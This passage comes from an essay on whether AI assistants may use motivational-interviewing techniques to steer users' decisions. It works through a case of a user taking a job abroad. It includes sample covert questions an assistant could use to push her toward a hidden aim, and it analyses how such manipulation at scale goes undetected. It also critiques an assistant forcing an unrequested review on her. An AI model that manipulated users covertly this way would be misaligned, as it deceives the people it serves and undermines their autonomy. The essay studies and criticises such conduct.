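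A more serious problem is that the assistant can steer users by mentioning some conflicts and not others. Suppose it comments whenever a user puts career ahead of family, but says nothing when someone who has always wanted to see the world turns down a job abroad to stay near her parents. Each comment would be open and accurate, but together they would push people toward a conventional life. Developers can test for this by reversing the details of a case and checking whether the model is equally likely to comment.

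The fourth position is that AI assistants should never use strategic evoking, because pursuing a hidden aim across millions of users is manipulation. The closest published support is OpenAI's red line against manipulation at scale, but it does not mention evoking, so the argument that follows goes beyond it.

Suppose an assistant questions everyone who is thinking of moving abroad with a hidden aim, and this changes the decision of one person in 200. No individual could notice, and a trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the effect. But among a million such people, 5,000 would decide differently because of an aim that none of them knew about. The company running the assistant could find the effect in its own data, and would then know about an influence that its users had no way of detecting. Counselors are never in that position. The small average effects in trials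 of MI are therefore less reassuring when the counselor is software with an enormous number of clients.

One reply is that an assistant may have no intentions, and on accounts such as Noggle's, manipulation depends on what the influencer is trying to do. But this would no longer excuse the company once its staff had seen the effect in the data and decided to leave it there, because they would then intend it.

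However, secrecy makes the influence wrong, not scale, although scale makes the consequences of secrecy worse. A television campaign against drunk driving reaches millions of people, but hardly anyone calls it manipulation, because its aim is obvious. The ban on all strategic evoking is therefore too broad. A smoker who opens MIBot has chosen the goal, and if the chatbot also explained that it would dwell on reasons to quit, there would be little to object to. A ban on only covert evoking would keep the convincing part of this position, and people who hold any of the other three positions could accept it.

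### Three replies to Nadia

The assistant could answer Nadia's request with a balanced review: "Before I write it, it may help to look at both sides. Going would give you new experience and a chance to live somewhere different, while staying would keep you close to the people and places you know. What do you think would be good about each?"

The assistant could write the email and add an open observation: "Here's the email. In the spring, you told me that family comes first. I don't know how this job fits with that, and you may have settled it already. If you haven't, asking about a later start date or paid flights home would be easier before you accept."

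The assistant could instead question Nadia covertly. It might begin, "Congratulations! I'll get to the email in a moment. What does putting family first look like for you in an ordinary week?" Nadia mentions reading to her daughter at bedtime. The assistant says her daughter really counts on her and asks what the girl would miss most. After Nadia answers, it says, "You want to be there for her. Where does Singapore fit in with that?"

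| Question | Balanced review | Open observation | Covert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Nadia wanted an email; the assistant adds a review she didn't request | Nadia, whose email is ready to send | The assistant or its developer |
| Who profits? | Nobody obvious | Nobody obvious | Perhaps the company, from a longer conversation |
| What power does the assistant use? | Very little | Its record of an old remark, which it reveals | The same record, and control over what she talks about |
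| Could it disclose the method? | Yes | It already has | Probably not without spoiling the effect |
| Does she have the means to change? | Not addressed | It suggests two things to negotiate | Not addressed |

The balanced review is fair, but Nadia asked for an email, and the review makes her do an exercise before she gets any help. It would be a good answer if she had asked whether to take the job, and the assistant could then replace its generic points with her own.

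The open observation does best overall. It uses a little more power than the balanced review, but Nadia gets what she asked for and can see where the remark came from. Accepting a job is hard to undo, so the assistant should make the observation before she sends the email. If it can send emails itself, it should wait for her answer before sending this one. The email to the employer shouldn't mention her family. According to Clubic, OpenAI tells its models to keep what users have confided out of messages to other people.

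The covert questions are almost the same as the ones Martin's counselor asked, and any one of them would be harmless coming from a friend. They are objectionable here because Nadia hasn't agreed to examine the decision and the assistant holds back her email while trying to change her mind. A fair test is to imagine the assistant adding, "I'm asking about bedtime because I think you should stay." If she would then stop answering, or answer very differently, the questions depended on her not knowing why the assistant asked them.

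A value as broad as family rarely determines a decision, so whoever picks the questions can do much to steer the decision. This weakens the defense that the covert questions appeal only to what Nadia herself cares about. The recruitment agency's assistant could appeal to the same value to get her to go, by asking what the salary could do for her daughter and what a girl might gain from growing up in two countries. Nadia would talk about family in both conversations but reach opposite conclusions.

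The questions might still help her, because she may have been so flattered by the offer that she hasn't thought about bedtime. After giving her the email, the assistant can ask whether she'd like to talk through how the move would affect her family. If she agrees, the assistant should ask what her family would gain as well as what they would lose.

### When the assistant has misread the value

Suppose the assistant makes its open observation and Nadia answers, "You've got that wrong. My husband and daughter are coming with me, and he's been out of work for a year. I'm doing this for them."

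The assistant should accept this and drop the subject. It could say, "Thanks for correcting me. The email is ready whenever you want to send it." If it keeps notes about her, it should correct them too. Otherwise it will repeat the mistake when she asks for help finding an apartment, which would defeat the purpose of limiting it to one remark.

A model trained in MI could handle this badly. If it has learned to look for a gap between values and conduct, it may classify her answer as sustain talk and reply with something perceptive-sounding but insufferable, like "Part of you needs this to be about them." American addiction counselors made a similar mistake when they treated drinkers' objections as denial. An assistant has to be able to concede the argument, so it can't count her disagreement as evidence that it was right.

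People sometimes use a value to excuse what they already want to do. Martin pointed to his dependability when his counselor attacked his drinking. But his counselor had just heard about the evening when he wouldn't drive his son, while the assistant has only one sentence from the spring. A human counselor could reasonably return to the subject in a later session that the client had agreed to, but Nadia hasn't agreed to any sessions. She also knows far more about her family than the assistant does.

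She might also give a less flattering answer. If she says, "I only said that to get out of the conference," there was no value to appeal to. If she says, "You're right, and I'm going anyway," the assistant read the value correctly, and she has decided that something else matters more this time. A model is most likely to press her with another question after the second answer. But ranking family first doesn't oblige her to put it first in every decision, and she has now weighed the conflict the assistant raised.

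Telling a user new facts is different from appealing to her values. If Nadia later asks the assistant to check the contract and it finds that the visa doesn't cover her husband and daughter, it should tell her immediately. She would need to know that even if she had never mentioned her priorities.
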